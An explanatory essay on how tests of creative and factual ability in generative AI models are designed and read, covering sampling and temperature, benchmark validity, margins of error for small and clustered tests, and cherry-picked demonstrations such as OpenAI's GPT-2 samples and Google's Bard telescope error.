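# Designing and Interpreting Tests of Creative and Factual Ability in Generative AI

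## What is measured when a generative model is tested

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to an input called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which generate text; image generators turn a written description into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of existing material, and nobody can list in advance everything a finished model will be able to do, so people find out by trying prompts on it. A user asks for a sonnet about a broken dishwasher, or for the year a bridge opened, and judges from the reply how creative or factually accurate the model is. Practitioners call this a vibe check, and developers do it with their own products too. A formal test, called an evaluation or a benchmark, fixes the prompts and the scoring beforehand so that other people can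 repeat it.

Whether a test is of creative or factual ability, the tester has to infer that ability from a sample of the model's outputs. The results also depend on chance, the model's settings, the choice of prompts and somebody's judgement of the outputs.

### Drawing one output from many

A language model builds a reply out of tokens, which are pieces of text. Anthropic's *Glossary* says that a token averages about 3.5 English characters for its model Claude. At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next. The software converts these scores into probabilities, randomly draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An early draw can therefore change the course of a whole story, and the same prompt usually gives a different output each time. Each such output is called a sample. Many image generators start from random noise and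 refine it into a picture, so they also produce something new on every run.

Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The software divides each score z by the temperature T, gives the token a weight of e^(z/T), and takes that weight's share of the total as the token's probability. *GenAI and GraphRAG*, teaching material from the database company Neo4j, gives an example with three candidate words. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 66.5% for "spaceman", 24.5% for "toy" and 9.0% for "friend". At 0.5 they become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%; at 2 they flatten to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The order of the words never changes. Raising the temperature guarantees only that unlikely words become more probable. Anthropic describes the result as "more creative and diverse outputs", but unlikely words do not necessarily make a better story. Even at a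 temperature of zero, identical inputs can still give different replies, partly because of how a provider's servers process requests in batches.

Testers often cannot set the temperature of the strongest current models. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Using GPT-6*, requires requests to omit temperature whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells programmers to omit it. Testers can still set an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. The default is high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing the two without setting the level gives Claude Fable 5.2 an advantage.

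Most people use a model through an app, and the app's maker has usually put a system prompt, or standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. For example, GPT-6 Astra tends to answer in lists and tables, and OpenAI supplies a sample instruction that asks for plain paragraphs instead. Two people who compare the same model in two apps may therefore be comparing two system prompts. Tools can affect the results more than the system prompt does. In retrieval, software looks up documents related to the prompt and passes them to the model along with the prompt, which can improve factual accuracy if the documents are good. A factual test with web search switched on measures the search engine and the model together. That test is appropriate if people will use the product with search on, but not if the claim is about what the model learned in training.

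### What a model can do and what it usually does

During a driving test, a learner slowly reverses into a tight space while an examiner watches. A year later, the same driver parks crookedly outside the supermarket two days out of five. Both show how well this person parks. Work psychologists call the first maximum performance and the second typical performance. *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson) describes them as what people can do and what they will do. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2013) traces the distinction to Lee Cronbach's 1960 work on selection tests and a 1988 paper on job performance by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli.

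A test of a generative model can measure capability, which is what the model can produce under good conditions, or typical performance, which is how often it succeeds on a stated kind of prompt under stated settings when nobody picks out the best outputs. Suppose a tester asks for a limerick twenty times and three of the twenty scan properly. The model can write a limerick that scans, but it usually fails to. Pass@k counts a prompt as solved if any of k samples succeeds, so the model's pass@20 on this prompt is 100%, while its mean success rate over the same twenty samples is 15%. If the tester posts only the best limerick, a reader who takes it for the ordinary result will greatly overestimate how often the model succeeds.

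Motivation explains part of the gap between what people can do and how they perform on a test. In a model, much of that gap comes from random sampling, the wording of the prompt, the settings and the tools. Elicitation is the work a tester puts into these to get the model's best performance. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while too much on too few prompts produces a setup that works only on those prompts.

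Cognitive scientists have long drawn a related distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, what somebody does on a given occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the subject but panics performs badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives both examples and criticizes people for applying the distinction to language models almost entirely to explain away successes. Failures need the same care, because they don't always show a lack of competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question. A model can similarly fail because the test requires an answer format it handles badly. How many samples are needed to tell a real inability from an unlucky draw is a statistical question.

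### Factual ability: the questions decide the score

A factual answer, such as the year a bridge opened, has the advantage that someone can look it up. Checking is slightly complicated because some facts change with time and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Software that can recognise all the wordings is often itself a language model. Still, two careful checkers with the same source will agree on most questions.

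Choosing which questions to ask is the harder problem, because a model's score depends on how difficult they are. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula from educational testing. If a test taker has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a is a positive number for how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers. With a = 1, a model with ability 1 should get about 73% of questions right at difficulty 0, and the same model should get about 27% right at difficulty 2. A claim such as "the model is 73% accurate" is therefore incomplete unless it says what the questions were, and there is no natural collection of "all facts" from which a tester could draw a neutral set.

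A model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact, and abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat the readiness to answer without the relevant knowledge as a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, and distinguish it from capability. In their formulas, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. A model that always guesses will hallucinate, and one that is too cautious will withhold answers it would have got right. A plain percentage of correct answers combines knowledge with willingness to guess, so two models can get the same score even if one has more knowledge and the other guesses more.

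### Creative ability: no answer key

A story has no correct answer to check it against, so someone has to choose criteria and judge the story by them. Most researchers start from a 2012 definition by the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness". Others call the first quality novelty and the second appropriateness, usefulness or value. If a bakery asks for a slogan, "purple wrench Tuesday" is new but useless, while "baked fresh daily" is apt but already common. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test built on marketing tasks, calls the first kind of failure noise and the second cliché. Some definitions add a third requirement, surprise, which *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) uses to separate ingenuity from straightforward problem-solving.

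*Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) points out that both terms of the standard definition of creativity, originality and effectiveness, are underdefined, so agreement on the definition is weaker than it looks. Effectiveness may mean usefulness, fitness for a purpose or aesthetic pleasure, and an output can have one of these without the others. For originality, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of human history. *Creative Priming* (2026) argues that the two are converging for language models, because a model that has absorbed nearly everything humans have written will find little that is new to it but not to everybody. Even if this is true, an outside tester cannot search all of human history or, usually, the model's training data. In practice, the tester measures how far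 an output is from a reference set of other outputs, which is also how *Creative Priming* defines originality. The result therefore depends on the reference set, just as the result of a factual test depends on the questions chosen. For example, a limerick may seem original compared with twenty others by language models but stale compared with a collection written by humans.

Creativity can also be a property of a single output or of a model over many outputs. A model asked once for a bakery slogan may write a charming one, but if asked ten times, it may repeat that slogan with one word changed. *Creativity Benchmark* therefore requires quality in each reply and variety across replies, which a single trial cannot show.

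A test based on prompts measures only the product. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) observe that someone who looks only at products can reasonably call a model's outputs as creative as a person's, while someone who cares about the process or the creator can reach the opposite conclusion about the same text. No score will settle that disagreement, because it is about what "creative" means.

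People are the obvious judges of a model's writing, but they are slow and costly to recruit, they differ in taste, and their verdicts depend on how well they know the form. Computed measures, such as counts of repeated phrases, are cheap and exact, but they capture much simpler properties than whether a story is good. A model judge, a language model that scores the outputs of other models, is also cheap and fairly easy to rerun, but using one assumes that its verdicts resemble those of human readers, which testers have to check each time.

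### The parts of an evaluation

Any test of a model, even a vibe check, has five parts: a claim, a set of prompts, sampling settings, a way of judging the outputs, and an analysis that relates the judgements to the claim. In a vibe check, most of these parts are unstated. Two invented examples show how to state them.

| Part | A factual test | A creative test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model knows when European bridges opened | Adult readers prefer model A's limericks to model B's |
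| Prompts | 300 bridges, drawn at random from a register | 50 topics from requests that users typed |
| Sampling settings | Web search off, stated effort level, five samples per question | One system prompt for both models, four samples per topic, none discarded |
| Judging | Comparison with the register | Readers choose between two limericks without knowing which model wrote which |
| Analysis | Shares of right, wrong and declined answers, with margins of error | Share of pairs that A wins, with a margin of error |

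Other writers divide the process differently. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance from the US standards institute in January 2026, has three stages: setting objectives, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) distinguish a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number.

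The right sampling settings depend on the claim being tested. *Best Practice* (2026), a joint document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises that judging should always be the same for every model in a comparison, but prompts and settings need not be. Everything must stay fixed if the claim is about how models respond to one particular prompt. A claim about the best each model can do may need different prompts, because a model's response to a prompt that confuses it is little evidence of its best performance.

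The prompts come from four main sources. Some are written by experts, which gives precise control over what each prompt asks but also builds in the experts' idea of what is interesting or hard. Others are taken from records of real use. These are often vague and misspelled, as real requests are, but they represent the users of one product at one time, and many have no checkable answer. A third source is templates, which are sentences with slots, such as "a [colour] [animal] on top of a [colour] [object]". A program can fill the slots to make thousands of prompts that differ in one respect at a time. Such prompts are excellent for finding out which differences matter, but they are rather unlike what a person would type. Finally, a tester can collect a large pool of questions, run existing models on it, and keep the questions those models got wrong. The resulting set leaves plenty of room to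 measure improvement, but a score on it does not estimate how often a model errs on ordinary questions, and it probably understates the ability of the models used for filtering more than that of other models.

Many test sets also take material from older test sets or from school and professional exams, so whatever shaped the originals also affects the new tests. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's results on them are a poor guide to how well it handles arithmetic with harder numbers.

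### Whether the test measures what it should

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly. GSM8K problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer may reflect any of the three. Strict rules about answer format add another skill that the tester never meant to measure. In tests of creative work, the usual danger is measuring a convenient substitute for creativity, such as the number of rare words, which a program can count far more easily than it can detect a good idea.

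Reliability is the degree to which repeating the test or changing the judge gives the same result. Testers check it by drawing several samples for each prompt and measuring how often independent judges agree. Reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, a count of rare words is always the same for a given text but may have nothing to do with creativity.

Contamination means that the test prompts or their answers were in the model's training data, so a good score may come from memory. This can happen unintentionally, because popular test questions spread across the internet and developers train on text from the internet. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower form of contamination, in which developers repeatedly try new techniques against a well-known benchmark and keep those that raise the score, until their methods are fitted to that benchmark.

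Testers usually use held-out prompts, which they keep secret so that no developer can train or tune a model on them. The prompts are harder to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's own servers, because every test sends them there. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a program in which developers instead submit their models to NIST, which runs them on unreleased data in a closed environment. Because outsiders cannot read the questions in a held-out set, they have to trust the tester that the questions are sound.

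## What a handful of outputs can and cannot prove

In mid-2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. Some people had direct access, and many more used a version of it in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. Enthusiasts posted poems and parodies that GPT-3 had written, critics posted its mistakes, and each side accused the other of relying on the wrong outputs. The same dispute can arise over any model that people test by trying prompts.

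### Why a failure proves less than a success

The writer Gwern Branwen, who had spent weeks getting GPT-3 to write poetry and fiction, proposed the rule that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. If a model writes a good parody of a poet, it is able to write one, even if later attempts fail. If it fails, the tester learns only that one prompt did not work with one set of settings. Branwen compared this to an intelligence test, which a bored or hostile child can easily fail but nobody does well on by accident.

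Some published failures disappeared when someone changed the set-up. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, collected questions that GPT-3 got wrong in the game AI Dungeon. When Douglas Summers-Stay put those questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. The game's makers had trained their version further on adventure stories, so Marcus and Davis had partly been testing the effects of that training.

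Wording had a similar effect. For *GPT-3*, a July 2020 post on arr.am, the blogger Arram Sabeti gave the model the title and author of an invented story and changed only the line above them. One version of the line described the story as an award-winning short story, and another as a story from fanfiction.net, a site for amateur writers. The prose was better with the first version, and there were more spelling mistakes with the second. The demonstration was small, with one title, four prompts and five outputs for each. Sabeti was the only judge, had predicted the result and knew which prompt had produced each story. He described the examples as free of cherry-picking but left out 4 of 24 outputs because they were not stories. An estimate of how often such a prompt produces a story would have to include those four.

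Sampling settings can completely hide an ability. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 45% and the wrong one 55%. At temperature zero it will answer wrongly every time, so a hundred runs provide no more information than one. At temperature 1 it will answer correctly almost half the time.

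The opposite worry appears in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum discussion from the same period. Its opening post lists ways casual testers fool themselves. They undo an output and try again, trim the text where it starts to ramble, and share only the interesting transcripts, and other people then pass on the most interesting of those. A commenter replied that bad prompting was the larger bias. Picking the best outputs can make a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries seem to succeed every time, but a bad prompt can reduce a reliable success to one in billions.

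### What else can produce a success

Branwen's rule works only if the success came from the ability in question and not from something else, such as luck. Random guessing would get about half of all true-or-false questions right, so one correct answer to such a question is very weak evidence. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a sonnet that scans and makes sense.

With longer outputs, the model may have reproduced something from its training data. A commenter in the forum discussion raised this possibility about GPT-3's arithmetic. Testers had taken its success at adding numbers of up to three digits as a sign that it had learned to add, but it might have stored the answers in something like a lookup table. A table covering every pair of numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries, while one covering every pair of five-digit numbers needs about eight billion, so defenders of GPT-3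 pointed to its occasional success with longer numbers. The commenter still wanted somebody to study the wrong answers, which were not random and might reveal what the model was doing instead of adding.

The prompter may also have contributed to the output. Someone who repeats a yes-or-no question until the answer is right has supplied the answer. Prompters contribute less, but still contribute, when they cut a story off at its best line or write the first three sentences of a parody and let the model continue.

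The rule also needs a limit. A defender can respond to any failure by saying that a better prompt exists, and trivially one always does, because a prompt can contain the answer. Without a limit, nobody can test a claim that a model is unable to do something. The tester therefore has to state in advance how many prompts to try, who will write them, how many samples to draw and how much help a prompt may give. A public bet on whether an image generator will produce certain pictures by a set date is one way to fix such terms. The tester might then report that ten prompts by experienced users, with twenty samples each, produced no successes. Other people can check that claim, although it is weaker than saying the model can't do the task.

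Finally, the rule applies only to claims about capability. Most people choosing a model for everyday work care about its typical performance, and failures count as much as successes when judging that.

### Twenty tries

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5% and n is 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A tester who draws twenty samples and posts the best one will usually have a success to show, even though the model fails 95% of the time.

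If each sample succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n samples is at most n times p. So if a tester drew twenty samples, selection exaggerated the success rate by at most a factor of twenty. There is no such limit on the harm a bad prompt can do, which supports the commenter who called bad prompting the larger bias. But readers can apply the limit on selection only if the tester reports n, and AI Dungeon did not let users save discarded attempts.

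A perfect record on a small test proves little. If a model's true failure rate is f, it gets through twenty tries without a failure with probability (1 − f)^20. This probability drops below 5% only when f is above 1 − 0.05^(1/20), which is 13.9%. So at 95% confidence, twenty good answers out of twenty are compatible with a model that gets about one answer in seven wrong. Likewise, after twenty failures out of twenty, the success rate could still be about 14%. At that rate, about 95 out of 100 other testers who drew twenty samples each would see at least one success.

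| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success if the model succeeds 5% of the time | Highest success rate compatible with no successes (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

For more than about twenty tries, the last column is close to 3 divided by the number of tries. These limits apply only to the prompt and settings the tester used, so a hundred failures with a badly worded prompt show only that this prompt seldom works.

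### The margin of error of a score

In most tests, a model answers many questions once each rather than one question many times. If it gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is the typical distance between the observed score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so the margin is about 8 points in each direction. With the same score on 1,000 questions, the margin is about 2.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

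These formulas are much older than language models, but people who tested language models seldom used them. Miller (2024), who worked at Anthropic, complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that developers printed the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. He proposed treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an imaginary infinite population of questions, so that the standard statistical methods of other sciences would apply. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks published up to 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

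The difference between two models' scores includes the error of both. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the models answered separate sets of questions, the difference has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. A lead of 10 points could then be chance. The tester can reduce this error by giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, the standard error of the difference falls to 4 points.

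Miller gives the example of two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher than Dreadnought on a mathematics test, 3.1 points lower on a programming test and 2.7 points lower on a multilingual test. Only the mathematics result is good evidence of a difference, although it is the smallest of the three gaps. After a paired analysis, the 95% interval for Galleon's lead in mathematics runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both of its deficits include zero. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions and the programming test only 164. The multilingual test has 2,500, but these are 250 problems translated into several languages, which makes the test less precise than its size suggests.

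### Fifty samples from five prompts

A tester who wants more data without writing more prompts can draw ten samples from each of five prompts. The 50 outputs are not independent observations, because if one prompt happens to suit the model, all ten of its samples will probably be good.

Let r be the correlation between two samples from the same prompt, and let m be the number of samples per prompt. If a single sample has variance v, the sum of m samples has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean, (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r), compared with v/m for independent samples. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect, which survey statisticians have used for decades to plan interviews with several people from the same village or household. With m = 10 and r = 0.5 it is 5.5, so the 50 outputs from five prompts are only as informative as about nine independent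 ones. A score of 80% would then be uncertain by about 26 points either way, compared with 11 points for 50 independent outputs. Taking more samples from the same prompts hardly helps, because with r = 0.5 even a million samples from each of the five would be no more informative than ten independent ones.

The correlation can be even higher in practice. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompt templates. About 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.744. Treating all 495 runs of a model under one template as independent would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. But the same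 interval would be about twice as wide as it should be for predicting another run of the same 99 problems, because it counts the lasting differences between problems as random noise. With properly calculated intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to order with confidence, including the entire top three.

Repeating each question reduces the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's worked example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to certain to be answered correctly, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and unlimited answers reduce it by two thirds. Zhou and colleagues measured a much smaller benefit. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. They used a temperature of 0.3, which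 keeps runs similar to one another, so repetition should be more useful at higher temperatures.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above a half, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. This triples the variance between questions, which can't be reduced by asking each question more times.

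Creative tasks have the same problem, though its size depends on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), twelve models each answered ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times per prompt. A program scored the originality of the ideas. The choice of model accounted for 40.94% of the variance in originality, the prompt for 36.43%, the pairing of model and prompt for 12.07%, and repeated sampling of one model with one prompt for 10.56%. For the number of ideas in a reply, repeated sampling accounted for 33.70% of the variance and the prompt for 4.22%.

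These shares give a rough value of r for testing a single model, about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. Ten samples from each of five prompts would therefore be worth about six independent observations of originality and thirteen of quantity. Both values of r are specific to this experiment, in which all ten prompts were about a plastic bottle and some were deliberately very different from the rest. Each originality score was also the average for a whole reply, which held nearly 50 ideas on average, so it hides much of the variation between single ideas. A person who asks for one slogan or one limerick should expect chance to affect the result more than the 10.56% figure suggests. Haase and colleagues warn that with one sample per prompt, testers can mistake sampling noise for a real difference between prompts or models.

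Prompts can form clusters too. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates by changing names and numbers. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 of these problems and measured how much a small mathematical model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. The textbook design effect predicted somewhat less inflation, because it ignores that the 100-template draws used most of a small pool of templates, which made their scores unusually stable.

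Not every grouping matters this much. Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Testing fifty animals on fifty vehicles is probably closer to the template case. If many people all request a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, they are sampling a single prompt.

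Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which estimates the correlation from the results. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. The method is decades old. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, argues that the statistics already existed but testers lacked a standard tool for them.

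### When the test is small

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many tests are too small for this. Specialised questions are expensive to write, so some tests have only a few dozen. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula √(s(1 − s)/n) gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. If it gets 18 right, the 95% interval runs from 77% to 103%.

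Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true success rate. At 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse for smaller tests. They recommend replacing these with either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, pulls the estimate towards one half and cannot go past 0% or 100%. For 18 right out of 20, it runs from 70% to 97%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results, which gives a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution after S successes in N questions. For 20 right out of 20, both methods put the lower limit at about 84%. This is slightly below the 86% from the earlier calculation for twenty tries because these intervals allow for errors in both directions.

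Using the Wilson interval instead of the normal one makes little difference in the middle of the scale. For 80 right out of 100, the normal interval is 72% to 88% and the Wilson interval is 71% to 87%. Miller recommended the normal formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it is adequate for thousands. Their criticism matters most for tests with a few dozen questions and for scores near 0% or 100%, as in most vibe checks.

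Clustering makes a small test less reliable. In the simulations, clustered standard errors were also too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of the right width. In Qiu's experiments, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time when there were ten templates. When all the tasks in a software test came from one repository, resampling repositories never worked, because there was only one to draw from. Having five prompts is nearly as limiting, because they contain very little information about how much prompts differ. The practical solution is to write more prompts or use an estimate of r from earlier tests.

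### From a score to an ability

A narrow interval around a score does not show what the score measures. Every formula above treats the questions as random draws from a larger collection. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, and that 12.3% took all their questions from easily available datasets. For most benchmarks, then, the margin of error refers to a hypothetical collection of similar questions, and someone has to argue separately that those questions represent the ability being tested.

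Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a language model narrowed an initial 46,114 papers to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers chose the final set and filled in a questionnaire about each paper. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as a benchmark's makers suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better.

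The review is good evidence about how researchers design and report benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about whether any given benchmark is invalid, because a test can be sound even if its makers never published a justification for it. The judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The sample also excludes tests that companies release without peer review, so it misses much of what developers publish about their own models.

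In their review, Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a set of word problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics. They had reservations about treating a high score as a sign of general logical reasoning, which the questions do not establish.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to measure validity with statistics. The paper analyses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and common sense. Psychologists analyse human test results with factor models, which represent each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test. If several mathematics tests depend on one hidden ability, and tests of other subjects do not, this is evidence that the mathematics tests measure something in common.

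Larger language models tend to be better at everything, which creates a difficulty that does not arise in testing people. When Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the tests' shared variance, and that factor rose with model size. An earlier study had called such a factor "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets the hidden abilities depend on the logarithm of a model's size and relates ability to score by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, common-sense reasoning, and keeping track of many steps.

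The evidence for this model is mixed. Adding size improved two standard measures that balance accuracy against complexity, but made the plain fit slightly worse. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, which split the variance almost identically, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, which weakens the argument that the factor was only a stand-in for size.

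Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one group of questions at a time and predicting its scores from abilities estimated on the other groups. The new model beat its main rival on 12 of the 19 groups and had a lower average error (1.156 against 1.473). But a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single group of questions, about the order of events. The 4,395 AI models were also not independent, since the leaderboard they came from covered only 64 architectures.

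At best, these results show that researchers can study validity with data instead of only arguing about it. They do not show that the second factor is common-sense reasoning, because Kearns named the factors by looking at which questions grouped together. All the questions were multiple choice, so the three factors may not apply to writing a limerick or a bakery slogan.

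## Demonstrations and hands-on testing by developers

In medicine, a case report describes what happened to one patient or a few. Doctors tend to write up the cases that surprised them, so case reports can't be used to estimate how often a drug cures people. But a single well-documented case can establish that something can happen, and doctors have noticed many side effects this way before any trial looked for them.

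Developers show outputs at a launch, and their staff run informal trials beforehand. The value of both as evidence depends on how much the developer discloses about how many outputs it generated, who chose the prompts, which model version it used and who judged the results.

### GPT-2 and the unicorns

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and published a page of sample texts. The best-known sample continues an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI admitted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that a good sample took "a few tries", and it printed the number of tries above each text.

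| Subject of the prompt | Tries |
|---|---|
| Unicorns in the Andes | 10 |
| Stolen train carriage with nuclear material | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| A description of GPT-2 itself | 1 |
| Legolas and Gimli fighting orcs | 1 |
| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 |
| Victory speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy | 25 |
| A rant against recycling | 25 |

These eight texts took 70 tries in total. The labels don't show whether the staff stopped at the first text they liked or generated the full number and kept the best. If they stopped at the first, 25 tries suggests a success rate of roughly 4% for the Kennedy prompt. If they kept the best of 25, several of the others may have been nearly as good, and by the earlier limit on selection, the chosen text exaggerated the success rate by at most a factor of 25. Selection didn't remove every fault, since the chosen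 unicorn story calls its unicorns "four-horned".

OpenAI also estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about 50% of the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and said it could do badly on highly technical or obscure subjects. This estimate of typical performance is more useful than any of the eight texts, but OpenAI did not define "reasonable" or list the prompts behind the figure, so nobody could repeat the test. VentureBeat, whose reporters had tried the model, soon omitted the restriction to familiar topics, writing that OpenAI's models produced coherent text on the first try about half of the time, whatever the topic.

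In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that hand-picking the texts for its GPT-2 page was "some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed they were fairly representative. Readers could not check this at first, because the company withheld the full model and released only a much smaller one. In May 2019 it published about 250,000 unselected outputs for each combination of model size and sampling setting, so outsiders could see what GPT-2 typically wrote.

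### Bard and the telescope

In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its new rival to ChatGPT, with a short animation on Twitter. Olson (2023) reported in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that the prompt was a question about which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries a parent could tell a nine-year-old about. According to AppleInsider, Bard replied with three bullet points, one of which credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Fortune (2023) pointed out that a telescope in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004, 17 years before the James Webb was launched. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

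One wrong bullet point is very weak evidence of how often Bard made mistakes, but better evidence of how carefully Google checked its demonstration. Google could have used any prompt and any output, and a few minutes with a search engine would have exposed the error. Google told Reuters that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with outside testers.

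The case also suggests that a demonstration can be much better written than the model's usual output and still contain as many factual errors. Selection removes only the faults noticed by the person choosing the examples. Clumsy prose is obvious at a glance, but a false statement in a fluent, friendly paragraph looks just like a true one.

### A story about grief

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a story by a new model on X on March 11, 2025 (date from TechRadar's *ChatGPT just wrote the most beautiful short story*, 2025). The prompt was "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own artifice. Altman wrote that he had never been "really struck" by AI writing until then, and that the model "got the vibe of metafiction so right".

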